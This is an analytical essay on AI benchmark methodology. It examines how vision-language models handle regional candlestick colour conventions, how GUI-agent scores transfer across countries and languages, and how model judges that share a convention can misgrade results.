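In *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast share prices from charts and included the rule "GREEN = up, RED = down" in the prompt. They used the same prompt for American and mainland Chinese shares, although mainland screens normally show rises in red and falls in green. Other financial benchmarks leave models to work out what the colours mean, which is harder on some charts than on others.

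### What a candle's colour adds

In a candlestick chart, each candle's body is a bar between the opening price O and the closing price C, so its height is |C − O|. Thin lines called wicks, or shadows, extend from the body to the highest price H and the lowest price L, so the candle's full range is H − L.

*Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a share opens at 102.20 yuan and closes at 104.00, so the candlestick's body is 1.80 yuan tall. The body would have the same height and position if the share opened at 104.00 and closed at 102.20. Viewers usually rely on colour to tell which end is the close, so someone who uses the wrong colour rule gets the direction of the price change wrong and swaps the opening and closing prices.

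Many charts contain other clues that help a viewer read them when the colours change. A plus or minus sign gives the direction of the day's change, and a legend gives the colour rule. *StockGenChaR* (Qiu and Chersoni, 2025) lists printed opening, high, low and closing prices among the usual annotations on stock charts, and a viewer who can read them doesn't need the colour. Some charts also leave a candlestick's body hollow for a rise and fill it for a fall, which works in any colour if the app defines hollow bodies that way.

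Arrows can help too, but some don't show price movements. For example, Zhang and colleagues include a screenshot from Tongdaxin, a Chinese trading program, in which the large red arrows are part of a tutorial.

The price axis shows whether a share rose or fell over the whole chart, but not which end of a single candle is the close. Neighbouring candles can help, because shares often open near their previous close. Zhang and colleagues published the pixel positions of the candles in one chart, which has six green candles in a row on days 22 to 27, each lower than the one before. Green almost certainly means a fall on this chart, because each day then opens within two pixels of the previous close. If green meant a rise, the share would have had to drop by 77 to 133 pixels overnight and then partly recover, five times in a row.

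A model could therefore work out the colour rule from a full chart, even if the market isn't named. The limit on what a model can score from the image alone still applies to a single candle or candles from non-consecutive days.

### Which benchmarks state their colour rule

*MME-Finance* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has 1,171 questions in English and 1,103 in Chinese about financial images from "various mainstream platforms". The images include computer screenshots, phone screenshots and phone photos of computer screens. The researchers prompt models to answer as a financial expert, but they don't give a colour rule for the images in the prompt or the paper's text. Apps have different default colours and often let users change them, so the images may not all follow the same rule.

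Most of the 2024 models did worse on candlestick charts than on the English test as a whole. GPT-4o scored 58.3% on candlesticks and 63.2% overall, while Qwen2-VL-72B scored 60.1% and 65.7%. Gan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specialist knowledge these charts require. Confusion about colours may have contributed, but the questions range from reading printed numbers to giving investment advice, so the scores don't show how much.

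Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *VisFinEval*, a larger Chinese benchmark with 15,848 questions about eight kinds of financial image. They collected its candlestick charts from public financial websites, but their description of the data collection doesn't specify which colours those sites used. Mainland sites usually show rises in red, so it is reasonable to guess, but not certain, that these charts do too.

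One VisFinEval example has five questions about the same chart. The model has to identify the type of chart, explain what the price did, and eventually choose between buying on dips, selling on rallies and waiting. If it misread the colours early on, it could choose the wrong strategy several questions later. The best model scored 76.3% on the whole benchmark, but that figure doesn't separate colour mistakes from other errors.

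Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FinKLineBench, has 1,200 questions of 138 types and uses both computer-generated charts and real ones from financial platforms. The paper includes worked solutions for screenshots from Tongdaxin and Eastmoney, another Chinese platform. For both platforms, the code labels a candle bullish (closing above its open) if it has more red pixels than green. The questions about these screenshots don't state that rule, and the benchmark's description doesn't give a single rule for all its charts.

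Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model, Fin-Thinker. Its prompt has no colour rule and forbids the model to infer answers from "external market knowledge". This ban is probably meant to stop the model from recalling real prices, but taken literally, it would also stop the model from using the fact that mainland screens show rises in red.

| Benchmark | Candlestick images | Colour for a rise | Does the prompt give the rule? |
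|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Generated charts of Chinese and American shares | Green | Yes |
| FinKLineBench | Generated charts and real ones | Red in two published examples, otherwise unclear | Not in those examples |
| MME-Finance | Screenshots and phone photos | Unclear | No |
| VisFinEval | Charts from financial websites | Unclear | Unclear |

### Chinese shares in American colours

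Hu and colleagues collected prices from January 2015 to July 2025 for 300 shares in the HS300, an index of large mainland Chinese companies, and 500 shares in the American S&P 500. They used the same program for both markets to draw 193,524 daily and weekly charts, each with up to 50 candles. For each forecast, they gave a model a daily and a weekly chart of the same share and asked it to predict the share's return over the next 30 trading days.

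The charts use the same layout and colour rule in both markets, so neither can explain a difference between the Chinese and American results. The prompt also specifies what every candle means, so models don't lose marks for not knowing the colour convention on mainland Chinese screens.

This makes the charts less realistic, because a mainland investor with default settings wouldn't see these colours. A model that took green to mean a rise in every country would read all the charts correctly but misread the investor's screen. A good score on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that a model can read a Chinese trading app.

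The headings of the Chinese charts also include the share's code, such as 000001.SZ, where SZ stands for Shenzhen. A model that associates the code with China might sometimes treat red as a rise, even though the prompt gives a conflicting rule that it should follow. Hu and colleagues didn't test a version with red for rises, so their results can't show whether this happened.

Comparing the two markets doesn't answer the question either. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted a rise in 46.9% of the Chinese cases and 60.0% of the American ones. But the Chinese shares did rise less often, in 48.0% of cases compared with 53.7%, and other features of their charts may have led the model to predict fewer rises.

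Forecasting is also a poor test of whether a model can read a chart, because someone could read every candle correctly and still have little idea what the price will do next. Always predicting a fall would have been right in 52.0% of the 4,775 Chinese cases. Of the five models that Hu and colleagues tested on all of these cases, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 52.4%.

If misreading the colours had reversed every one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts, its accuracy would have fallen by only 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 47.6%. The models' scores on Chinese shares ranged from 49.4% to 53.5%, so even a complete reversal could look like an ordinary difference between models.

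### Questions that need the rule

FinKLineBench is better suited to finding colour mistakes because its questions are about prices already on the chart. Some questions, such as those about the longest run of candles of the same colour, have the same answer under either colour rule. Others involve counting bullish or bearish candles, so the answer depends on which colour means a rise.

A chart might show ten candles in this order, with R for red and G for green: R R G G G G R G G R. The longest run of one colour is four under either colour rule, but the number of bullish candles is four if red means a rise and six if green does. A model that gives four for the longest run and six for the bullish count has identified the colours correctly, but its bullish count is wrong if the chart comes from a mainland Chinese app with default colours.

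At least eleven question types mention bullish or bearish candles, and they make up about 8% of the benchmark. The colour rule can also affect questions that don't mention direction, such as which day had the highest closing price. The code in one published solution takes the close from the top of a red body and the bottom of a green one. A model that applied the opposite rule would use the opening price each time.

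A colour mistake can also spoil an otherwise correct answer. The Eastmoney question covers days 8 to 29 on the chart. It asks which day had the highest trading volume among those with a negative MACD, an indicator of price momentum, and whether that day's candle was bullish or bearish. The correct answer is day 25, bearish. The code found 1,896 green pixels and 48 red ones at that candle's position. A model that took green to mean a rise could find the right day but answer "day 25, bullish". It would get no credit, because FinKLineBench requires every part of an answer to be right.

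The published scores don't show how often this happens. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.7% on the most basic group of questions, so it can evidently see most features of a chart. But most question types in that group, such as counting candles or measuring a body, don't require knowing which colour means a rise. Its overall score was 33.2%, but many of the harder questions involve matching dates, comparing lines or combining several steps, so it could answer them incorrectly without making a colour mistake.

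Zhang and colleagues describe one error that involves colour. DeepEyesV2, a model that can run code while it examines an image, took a green volume bar as evidence that trading volume had increased, without comparing the heights of the bars. This fits a general association between green and "up", but it is only one answer from one model.

A model's wrong answers would be better evidence of which colour rule it uses than a comparison of its scores on the same-colour and bullish-candle questions. If it repeatedly gives the number of falling candles when asked for the number of rising ones, it is probably using the wrong rule. The score comparison wouldn't be conclusive because there are only nine questions of each type, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points either way.

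### A hundred candles under the wrong rule

Suppose a chart from a mainland Chinese app has 60 red candles for rises and 40 green candles for falls. A model that identifies every colour correctly but treats green as a rise will report 40 rises and 60 falls. It gets the direction of all 100 candles wrong, although its count of rises is off by only 20.

More generally, if u of n candles rose, the model reports n − u, so its count is wrong by |n − 2u|. If 52 of the 100 candles rose, the model reports 48, which looks like a small counting mistake. If 50 rose, its count is right even though it has misread every candle, so counts can't reveal the error in charts with equal numbers of rises and falls.

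Occasionally misreading a candle's colour changes the count of rises much less than using the wrong colour rule does. If a chart has 60 rising and 40 falling candles and a model misreads the colour of 5% of them, it will report about 59 rises on average with the right rule (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40) and about 41 with the wrong one.

The mistake can also reverse whether an investor appears to have made money. Suppose each of the 60 rises was 1 yuan, each of the 40 falls was 2 yuan, and every candle opened at the previous close. The share lost 20 yuan (60 − 80), but a model that added up the candle bodies under the wrong rule would report a gain of 20 yuan. It could catch its mistake by checking the price axis, where the last candle closes 20 yuan below the first one's open.

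### How to run a colour-swap test

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues showed models the same prices under both colour rules, and the main experiments on FinKLineBench didn't either. Their scores therefore don't measure how often reversed market colours cause mistakes.

A researcher could measure the effect of the colour rule by drawing the same 100 candles twice, once with red for rises and once with green, and keeping everything else the same. If 60 of the candles closed above their opening price, a model asked to count them should answer 60 for both charts.

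The researcher would ask the question in three ways. The first prompt would name no market. The second would name a market whose default colours match the chart, Shanghai for red rises and New York for green. The third would name no market but add a legend explaining the colours.

Each cell below gives the model's answer for the chart with red rises, followed by its answer for the chart with green rises.

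| No market named | Market named | Legend given | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | The model always takes green to mean a rise |
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 60, 60 | It can follow a stated rule but doesn't use the Shanghai rule |
| 40, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | It can use both markets' rules and takes green to mean a rise by default |
| 60, 40 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | It can use both markets' rules and takes red to mean a rise by default |
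| 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | It uses evidence other than colour, such as the gaps between candles |

The result in the second row could mean that the model hasn't learned the Shanghai rule, or that it has learned the rule but didn't apply it. Asking the model in plain text which colour marks a rise in Shanghai would help to distinguish these explanations. The researcher should also ask how many candles are red, to check that the model can detect the colours.

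The last row could be misleading, because a model that always reported the size of the larger group would answer 60 every time. To rule this out, half the charts should have more falls than rises. The researcher should also report group accuracy, because a model that always read green as a rise would get half of the individual charts right but no complete pairs.

To check whether a model is inferring the colour rule from the gaps between candles, the researcher could run the test once with consecutive days and once with scattered days, where the gaps don't show which rule applies. A model that did well only on the consecutive days would probably be using the gaps. On the scattered days, a prompt that names no market and gives no legend has no single correct answer, so the scoring should accept a reply that gives the count under each rule.

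A fourth prompt could recreate the conflict in Hu and colleagues' Chinese charts by naming Shanghai but giving a legend with green for rises. The correct answer would still be 60, because the legend sets the colours for that chart. If the model answered 40 here but followed the same legend when the prompt named no market, the usual Shanghai colours would be overriding the legend.

The test would need a few hundred different price series rather than one chart shown many times. With 400 independent series, an error rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Hu and colleagues' data would supply more than enough series, and the opening and closing prices would give the correct answers without human labelling.

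The researchers could also use their forecasting task as a colour-swap test by measuring consistency instead of accuracy. They could reverse the colours on every chart and change the prompt to "RED = up, GREEN = down". The prices would be the same, so a model that followed the stated rule should make nearly the same forecasts. Some forecasts may vary between runs anyway, so the researchers would also need to repeat the original test. If reversing the colours changed the forecasts much more than repeating the test did, the model would be reacting to the colours themselves, even if its forecasts were no better than chance both times.

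## What tests on one country's apps show about use in another

An AI agent might open a brokerage app, find a share and place an order, using only screenshots to see the phone. If its developer tested it only on American apps, its score may be a poor guide to how well it handles Chinese ones. Testing it in a second country helps, but the language, apps, layout and visual conventions may all change at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused any difference in the score.

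### How researchers test agents on screens

In an interactive benchmark, the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a tap at certain coordinates. The device performs the action and returns a new screenshot, and this repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. A program then usually checks the outcome, such as whether the phone now has an alarm set for 6 p.m. The agent can reach that outcome by any route.

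A static benchmark instead uses recorded screens, and the agent gets credit for predicting the action a person took next on each one. These scores look much higher because they count single steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 91% of steps right would complete an eight-step task without a mistake only 47% of the time (0.91⁸).

### Interface conventions that vary

Arabic, Hebrew and Urdu run from right to left, and software in these languages often mirrors the whole screen. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) tested agents on Mac apps that do this in Arabic. Mirroring changes the layout, so a button near the left edge in English moves to the right edge. It can also reverse a visual convention, such as the direction of the "back" arrow, which usually points left in an English app and right in an Arabic one.

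In Japan, a circle marks a correct answer and a cross marks a wrong one, and a teacher may use a tick to mark a mistake. Japanese PlayStation games traditionally used the circle button to confirm and the cross to cancel, while Western games usually used the cross to confirm. With the PlayStation 5, Sony made the cross the confirm button in Japan too, so the expected answer to a test question based on the older consoles could now be wrong.

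Dates cause trouble because the month-first and day-first readings are often both plausible. 03/04/2026 is 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. The order of confirm and cancel buttons depends more on the operating system than on the country. Windows usually puts "OK" to the left of "Cancel" and macOS usually does the reverse, so an agent can encounter both orders within the United States.

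### What an English score can hide

In *SpiritSight Agent*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tuned one copy of an agent on English web tasks and another on both English and Chinese web tasks. They measured the share of steps each copy got right.

| Training tasks | English test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.6% | 24.5% |
| English and Chinese | 49.2% | 49.3% |

Someone who tested both copies only in English would have found a difference of 0.6 points and missed one of 24.8 points.

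The second copy also had more training data overall, but the extra data barely helped it in English. Its gain in Chinese therefore probably came from the Chinese examples. They could have taught it to read Chinese instructions, navigate Chinese websites, or interpret local symbols. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the language, websites, and symbols all changed together in the Chinese tasks.

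Testing only on Chinese apps has the same weakness in reverse. *AgentCPM-GUI* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAGUI, a static benchmark of Chinese Android apps. The paper's own agent matched the recorded action on 91.3% of steps, compared with 70.3% for UI-TARS-7B. On the English benchmark AndroidControl, UI-TARS-7B led by 74.4% to 69.2% when the instructions gave only the overall goal.

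CAGUI comes from the same collection of recordings as the agent's Chinese training data, which gave the agent an advantage. The agent's 21-point lead therefore isn't good evidence that Chinese design conventions caused UI-TARS-7B's lower score, though Zhang and colleagues may be right that those conventions are substantially different.

*SecAgent* (2026) similarly describes an agent that beat all its rivals on a Chinese benchmark its own developers created. For two English benchmarks, they claim only that it beat open models of its size and was comparable to some larger ones.

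### When the apps change too

*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 14 English and 20 Chinese apps. It ran the English apps on an emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer, and the Chinese apps on a physical phone, so the two groups differed in device as well as language.

| Agent | English apps | Chinese apps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.3% | 28.2% |
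| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.3% | 2.1% |

The published percentages are consistent with 75 English tasks and 142 Chinese ones. With samples of that size, Gemini's 4-point advantage on Chinese apps could easily be due to chance. Qwen's 25-point fall has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is probably real.

Qwen comes from a Chinese company, so its result doesn't fit well with the idea that models do best on apps from their own country. The mix of apps may matter more than a model's origin, because the English tasks include many for calculators, clocks and phone settings, and agents generally did better on tools and system apps than on crowded social and lifestyle apps. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether each agent had succeeded, which is another reason for caution about its lead on Chinese apps.

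In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of nine Chinese and eight English apps, including WeChat and WhatsApp. They ran all the apps on the same version of Android with the same screen size to remove differences between devices, and reset each app before every task so advertisements and recommendations couldn't change the result.

The four best agents scored 18 to 21 percentage points higher on the Chinese apps than on the English ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 60.1% of the Chinese tasks and 40.2% of the English ones, and GPT-5.5 completed 58.7% and 40.5%. The Chinese tasks were probably easier, since all four agents come from American companies and are unlikely to understand Chinese conventions better than American ones.

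Differences in task difficulty can hide an agent's failures abroad. Suppose another country's tasks are 20 points easier than those at home, but the agent loses 10 points there because it misreads local conventions. It would still score 10 points higher there than at home, and its developer would see no sign of a problem.

### How much a new app costs without a new country

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the app itself. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 task templates, each with a fixed goal such as setting an alarm or adding a contact, and 52 apps in which to carry them out. Eleven of the apps come from AndroidWorld, an established benchmark, and 41 are new. A person checked that each task could be done in each app with the basic actions available to the agent.

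Eleven of the 13 agents worked alone from the instruction and completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. The other two used a second model to choose where to tap. Across all 13 agents, the average was 43.6% in the original apps and 31.4% in the new ones.

Strong agents had further to fall. On task templates taken from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 81.1% to 52.1%.

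Tran and colleagues wrote 52 new task templates to check whether scores fell because some agents had already trained on AndroidWorld's tasks. The average fall was almost the same on the new templates (13.8 points) as on the old ones (13.3). Familiarity with the original apps could still explain part of the fall, and so could those apps being easier to use.

A lack of planning doesn't seem to have been the agents' main problem. When the researchers gave five agents a list of steps that would work in any suitable app, success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. Knowing that the next step is to save the contact doesn't help an agent much if it can't find the save button.

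In AnyAppBench, which wasn't designed to compare countries or languages, an agent's score can fall by 11 or 12 points when it switches from one notes or calendar app to another. An agent whose score falls by the same amount in a foreign app may therefore have had no trouble with that country's conventions.

### When the app stays the same

The opposite approach is to keep the app and change its language. In *MPR-GUI*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected matching phone screenshots in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. Their benchmark, MPR-GUI-Bench, has 12,936 multiple-choice questions about what buttons do, where they are, and what the user is trying to achieve. The overall score weights eight kinds of question differently.

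| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.1 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4 | 70.5 | 62.7 | 63.5 |

Most models did best in English, though Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in Chinese. Because the screens match, differences between apps can't explain much of the gap.

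The questions about what buttons do and what visual cues mean come closest to testing conventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.0% on these in English and 81.6% in French and Thai, but only about 54% in Russian and Japanese. Unfamiliar symbols seem an unlikely cause of the lower scores, since the screens are matched and the model did almost as well in Thai as in English.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal representations of non-English screens to be more like those of the English versions. This improved non-English results by an average of 6.5%, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how the models handle language. But the same adjustment could cause errors where two countries use opposite conventions. For example, if a model represents a British date more like an American one, it might choose the wrong month.

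Matching screenshots across six languages is the benchmark's strength, but it limits the test to apps that exist in all six, which excludes local apps with their own ways of doing things. None of the six languages is written from right to left, either.

### Does mirroring explain the Arabic results?

macOSWorld does include a right-to-left language. Its agents carried out 171 tasks on Macs set to English, Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, with instructions in the same language. The average success rate was 19.3% in English and 13.7% in Arabic, the lowest of the five.

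Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble with Arabic script, the mirrored layout, or both. They describe Claude's agent clicking where a button would have been on an unmirrored screen, which is fairly direct evidence that it sometimes relied on the wrong layout. But the overall scores don't show how often this happened.

Claude's agent completed 44.4% of tasks in English and 31.6% in both Arabic and Chinese. Mac screens are mirrored in Arabic but not in Chinese, so a drop of nearly 13 points can occur without mirroring.

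OpenAI's agent's success rate on system and interface tasks fell from 41.4% in English to 13.8% in Arabic, but on file management it rose from 27.6% to 37.9%. With 29 tasks in each group, a few lucky or unlucky runs could account for some of these differences. These agents date from early 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about language in *LoWAgent*. They built six websites and translated each into Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, keeping the code and underlying records the same. In most tasks, the agent receives the page as text, with numbered lists of links and forms but no picture, so it doesn't see the layout.

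| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

GPT-6 Luna lost 15.6 points in Urdu, a right-to-left language, though it was shown no mirrored screens. If an agent lost as much on Urdu screenshots, the language alone might likewise be the cause. The other two models lost even more in Amharic, which runs from left to right.

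The websites also show that a translated test can easily leave out conventions. Monjur and colleagues localised the script, most prices and, except in Amharic, the digits. But they kept dates in the international year-month-day format, so an agent never had to work out whether a date like 03/04 meant 4 March or 3 April.

Pop-ups lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rate more than any change of language did. When the researchers added a cookie notice and an advertisement, the rate fell from around 80% to below 20% in every language. The agent had to click "No thanks" on the advertisement, but the link to install an app always came first. If only one country's sites had pop-ups, researchers comparing countries could easily mistake such failures for cultural ones.

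A separate set of 150 LoWAgent tasks includes screenshots, and agents did worse on them in the four other languages than in English. However, the agents still receive the numbered text, and the Urdu tasks mirror the layout as well as changing the language.

There appear to be no 2026 results for agents using Hebrew or Arabic apps from screenshots. *MAPS* (2025), a text-based test, includes Hebrew. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, its agent averaged 47.5% in English, 35.9% in Hebrew and 35.8% in German. The score was therefore about as far below English in German, which is written left to right, as in Hebrew, which is written right to left.

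*J-tau* (2026) tests agents that talk to customers in Japanese and call software tools, so it doesn't show how they would read a circle or a cross on a screen.

### What a score from one region supports

The tests differ mainly in what they keep fixed:

| Test | Language | App or website | Layout | Visual conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiritSight | Changes | Changes | Changes | May change |
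| ProBench | Changes | Changes | Changes | May change |
| AppSim-Bench | Changes | Changes | Changes | May change |
| AnyAppBench | Not compared | Changes | Changes | May change |
| MPR-GUI-Bench | Changes | Fixed | Mostly fixed | Mostly fixed |
| macOSWorld | Changes | Fixed | Mirrored in Arabic | May change |
| LoWAgent, text tasks | Changes | Fixed | Hidden from the agent | Mostly hidden |

None of them changes a visual convention while keeping the other three things fixed.

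A good score on American apps is evidence that an agent can use those apps, in English, on that kind of device. It is weaker evidence about other American apps, and weaker still about Japanese or Egyptian ones. A developer who wants to know whether the agent will work in Cairo should test it in Arabic on the apps people use there, even if the causes of some failures remain unclear.

If the agent scores lower in Cairo, that is a good reason to delay the release or warn users, but the developer can't tell from the score alone what to fix. More Arabic text in training might solve a language problem but do little for an agent that keeps tapping the wrong side of the screen.

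### Changing only the convention

Tests of text-based agents already separate some of these causes. *SEATauBench* (2026) starts with everything in English, then translates only the conversation or only the descriptions of the software tools, and finally translates everything. Researchers could test screens the same way.

Dates would make a simple first test. The agent uses a booking app in English and has to choose the train on 3 April 2026. The app offers two trains, marked 03/04/2026 and 04/03/2026. The instruction specifies that the app uses British dates in one version and American dates in the other. The language, app, layout and goal stay the same, but the correct train changes.

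An agent that always puts the month first would choose 04/03/2026 in both versions. This would correctly book 3 April in the American version but book 4 March in the British one. Group accuracy would catch the error because it requires the agent to get both versions right. The trains should appear in random order, since a list in date order could reveal which date format the app uses.

A benchmark will also miss confusion between day-first and month-first dates if all its test dates fall after the 12th of the month. Only days 1 to 12 can be mistaken for a month, so 144 dates a year (12 × 12) can be read in either order. Twelve of these, such as 04/04, mean the same thing either way. That leaves 132 of 365 dates, or about 36%, that an agent could misread.

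Mirroring needs a slightly larger test because it normally comes with a change of language. Android has a developer setting that forces a right-to-left layout in any language, so a researcher could mirror an English app that supports it. A special build of the app could show Arabic text without mirroring. Suppose an agent had these success rates:

| Text | Normal layout | Mirrored layout |
|---|---|---|
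| English | 60% | 54% |
| Arabic | 50% | 42% |

The usual comparison, between normal English and mirrored Arabic, would show a drop of 18 points. Mirroring alone accounts for 6 points and Arabic text alone for 10. The remaining 2 points appear only when the agent has to handle both.

The positions of the agent's mistaken taps would provide further evidence. Mirroring a screen W pixels wide moves a button from x to W − x, so on a 1,080-pixel-wide screen, a button 90 pixels from the left edge moves to 990. An agent that keeps tapping at 90 is probably using the unmirrored layout, while one that taps all over the screen has some other problem.

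The researcher could leave every button in place and reverse only the "back" and "forward" arrows, to separate layout from the meaning of the arrow. A similar test could label two buttons with only a circle and a cross, and tell the agent which one confirms. A second instruction could name only the country, as in the colour-swap test, to check whether the agent knows the local rule.

Each version would need several runs. In MAPS, the same agent scored 50.9%, 44.5% and 47.0% on three runs of the English GAIA tasks, so two runs could differ by 6 points even if nothing on the screen had changed.

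## When a model judge shares the convention it is judging

Even a test that changes only the convention can give a wrong result if a model scores it. If an agent reads a British date with the month first and books the wrong train, a model judge that reads dates the same way will approve the booking, and the test will count the mistake as a success.

### Where a model's judgement enters

MME-Finance used GPT-4o at three stages. Gan and colleagues wrote sample questions for each task, GPT-4o used them to draft questions about every image, and people corrected the unsuitable drafts. GPT-4o then drafted the answers, which people also checked. For complex subjective questions, three finance researchers, each with over ten years' experience, had to agree on the reference answer. Finally, GPT-4o scored each tested model's reply from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer.

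GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B were both scorers and tested models, but there is no clear sign that either favoured itself. GPT-4o scored the English version and came second. Qwen2-VL-72B scored the Chinese version and came first there, but it also came first in English.

A model's default reading can cause different errors at each stage. When drafting questions, the model might ask on which day the price rose most, even though the chart doesn't show which colour marks a rise. When drafting answers, it might choose the wrong day. A reviewer who knows the market would correct the error, but one with the same default reading would probably approve it. Gan and colleagues give their experts' years of experience but not the markets they worked in.

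In NormViz, GPT-4o graded candidate pictures before local people saw them. If a filter rejects a correct picture because it looks wrong by another country's conventions, local raters never see it, which makes the error harder to correct.

Models that label other models' mistakes can also miss the ones that sound plausible. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 120 model outputs about scientific figures. GPT-4o ranked the four tested models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.80), but it caught only 7% of the cases in which people found invented content. The mistaken claim that a red price in Shanghai shows a loss is plausible in the same way, so a judge could easily miss it even if its overall ranking of models was good.

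### How a shared mistake becomes a good score

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made slightly more similar errors, and more accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different companies.

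They then used some models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the correct ones. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they shared. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

These were text questions. The problem is worse for a convention reversal, because if there are only two possible answers, such as "rise" and "fall", two models that are both wrong always agree.

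Suppose a test has 1,000 rise-or-fall questions about foreign charts, and 200 of them depend on a colour rule that is the reverse of the one used in the judge's home region. One model always applies the judge's home rule, and another applies the local rule. The models and the judge make no other mistakes.

| Hypothetical model | True score | Score from a judge with no reference answers |
|---|---|---|
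| Uses the judge's home rule | 80% | 100% |
| Uses the local rule | 100% | 80% |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order. A developer who relied on it would choose the model that misreads the foreign charts, and training on the judge's scores would make the better model worse.

A correct reference answer greatly reduces this problem. If the reference is "fall" and the reply is "rise", the judge can mark the reply wrong by comparing the two words, without interpreting what red means in Shanghai.

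A model judge works best when the question has a definite answer. Gan and colleagues had three experts score 100 replies from one model, then compared their scores with GPT-4o's. With the image supplied, the rank correlation was 0.835 on objective questions and 0.515 on subjective ones, where 1 would mean that GPT-4o and the experts ranked the replies identically. GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.57 points out of 5 on objective questions and 1.23 on subjective ones.

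The scoring rules can also penalise a colour mistake less on subjective questions. A reply can earn two points for using the reference answer's keywords, two for matching its meaning, and one for logic and grammar. A reply that advises buying when the reference answer is to sell could still earn two or three points if it mentions the right indicators and is fluently written. On an objective question with one answer, the same reversal should earn nothing.

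### Why more judges may not help

A panel of judges seems like an obvious solution, but it works only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges on a text-labelling task were worth only about two independent ones. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into an effective number of votes:

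effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made many of the same errors. It lists unstated conventions as one possible cause, along with shared training and overly literal reading, but its data can't separate them.

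A panel with one judge from China and one from the United States might still be useful for price colours if the two have different default readings. But a disagreement between them would show only that someone needs to check the chart.

### What 97% agreement measures

FinKLineBench includes one of the better-documented checks on a model judge. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to judge whether a correct answer had enough support in the chart and in the tested model's recorded work. For example, the tested model might name the right day after measuring the volume bar for a different day.

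To check these decisions, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 correct answers from each of six model set-ups. Two people independently labelled all 300 records without seeing GPT-5.6's label or which model had answered. They agreed on 297, and a financial expert settled the other three. GPT-5.6 matched the final human label on 291 of the 300, or 97.0%.

| | People: supported | People: not supported |
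|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: supported | 170 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6: not supported | 5 | 121 |

Some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected if each side had kept its overall share of "supported" labels but assigned them at random, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

People labelled 175 of the 300 records as supported, and GPT-5.6 labelled 174. The agreement expected by chance is (175/300 × 174/300) + (125/300 × 126/300), or about 0.513. The observed agreement was 0.970, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or 0.938. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

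Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one label is much more common than the others. If 97% of answers were supported, a judge that always said "supported" would agree with people 97% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. GPT-5.6 clearly did better than that. However, kappa doesn't correct for a shared convention. If the judge and the people all used the same wrong colour rule, both their agreement and kappa would still be high.

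The audit is good evidence that GPT-5.6 can apply Zhang and colleagues' criteria to this kind of record. It is much weaker evidence about colour mistakes, because the sample included only answers that already matched the reference. If a model answered "bullish" and the reference was "bearish", that answer was not in the sample.

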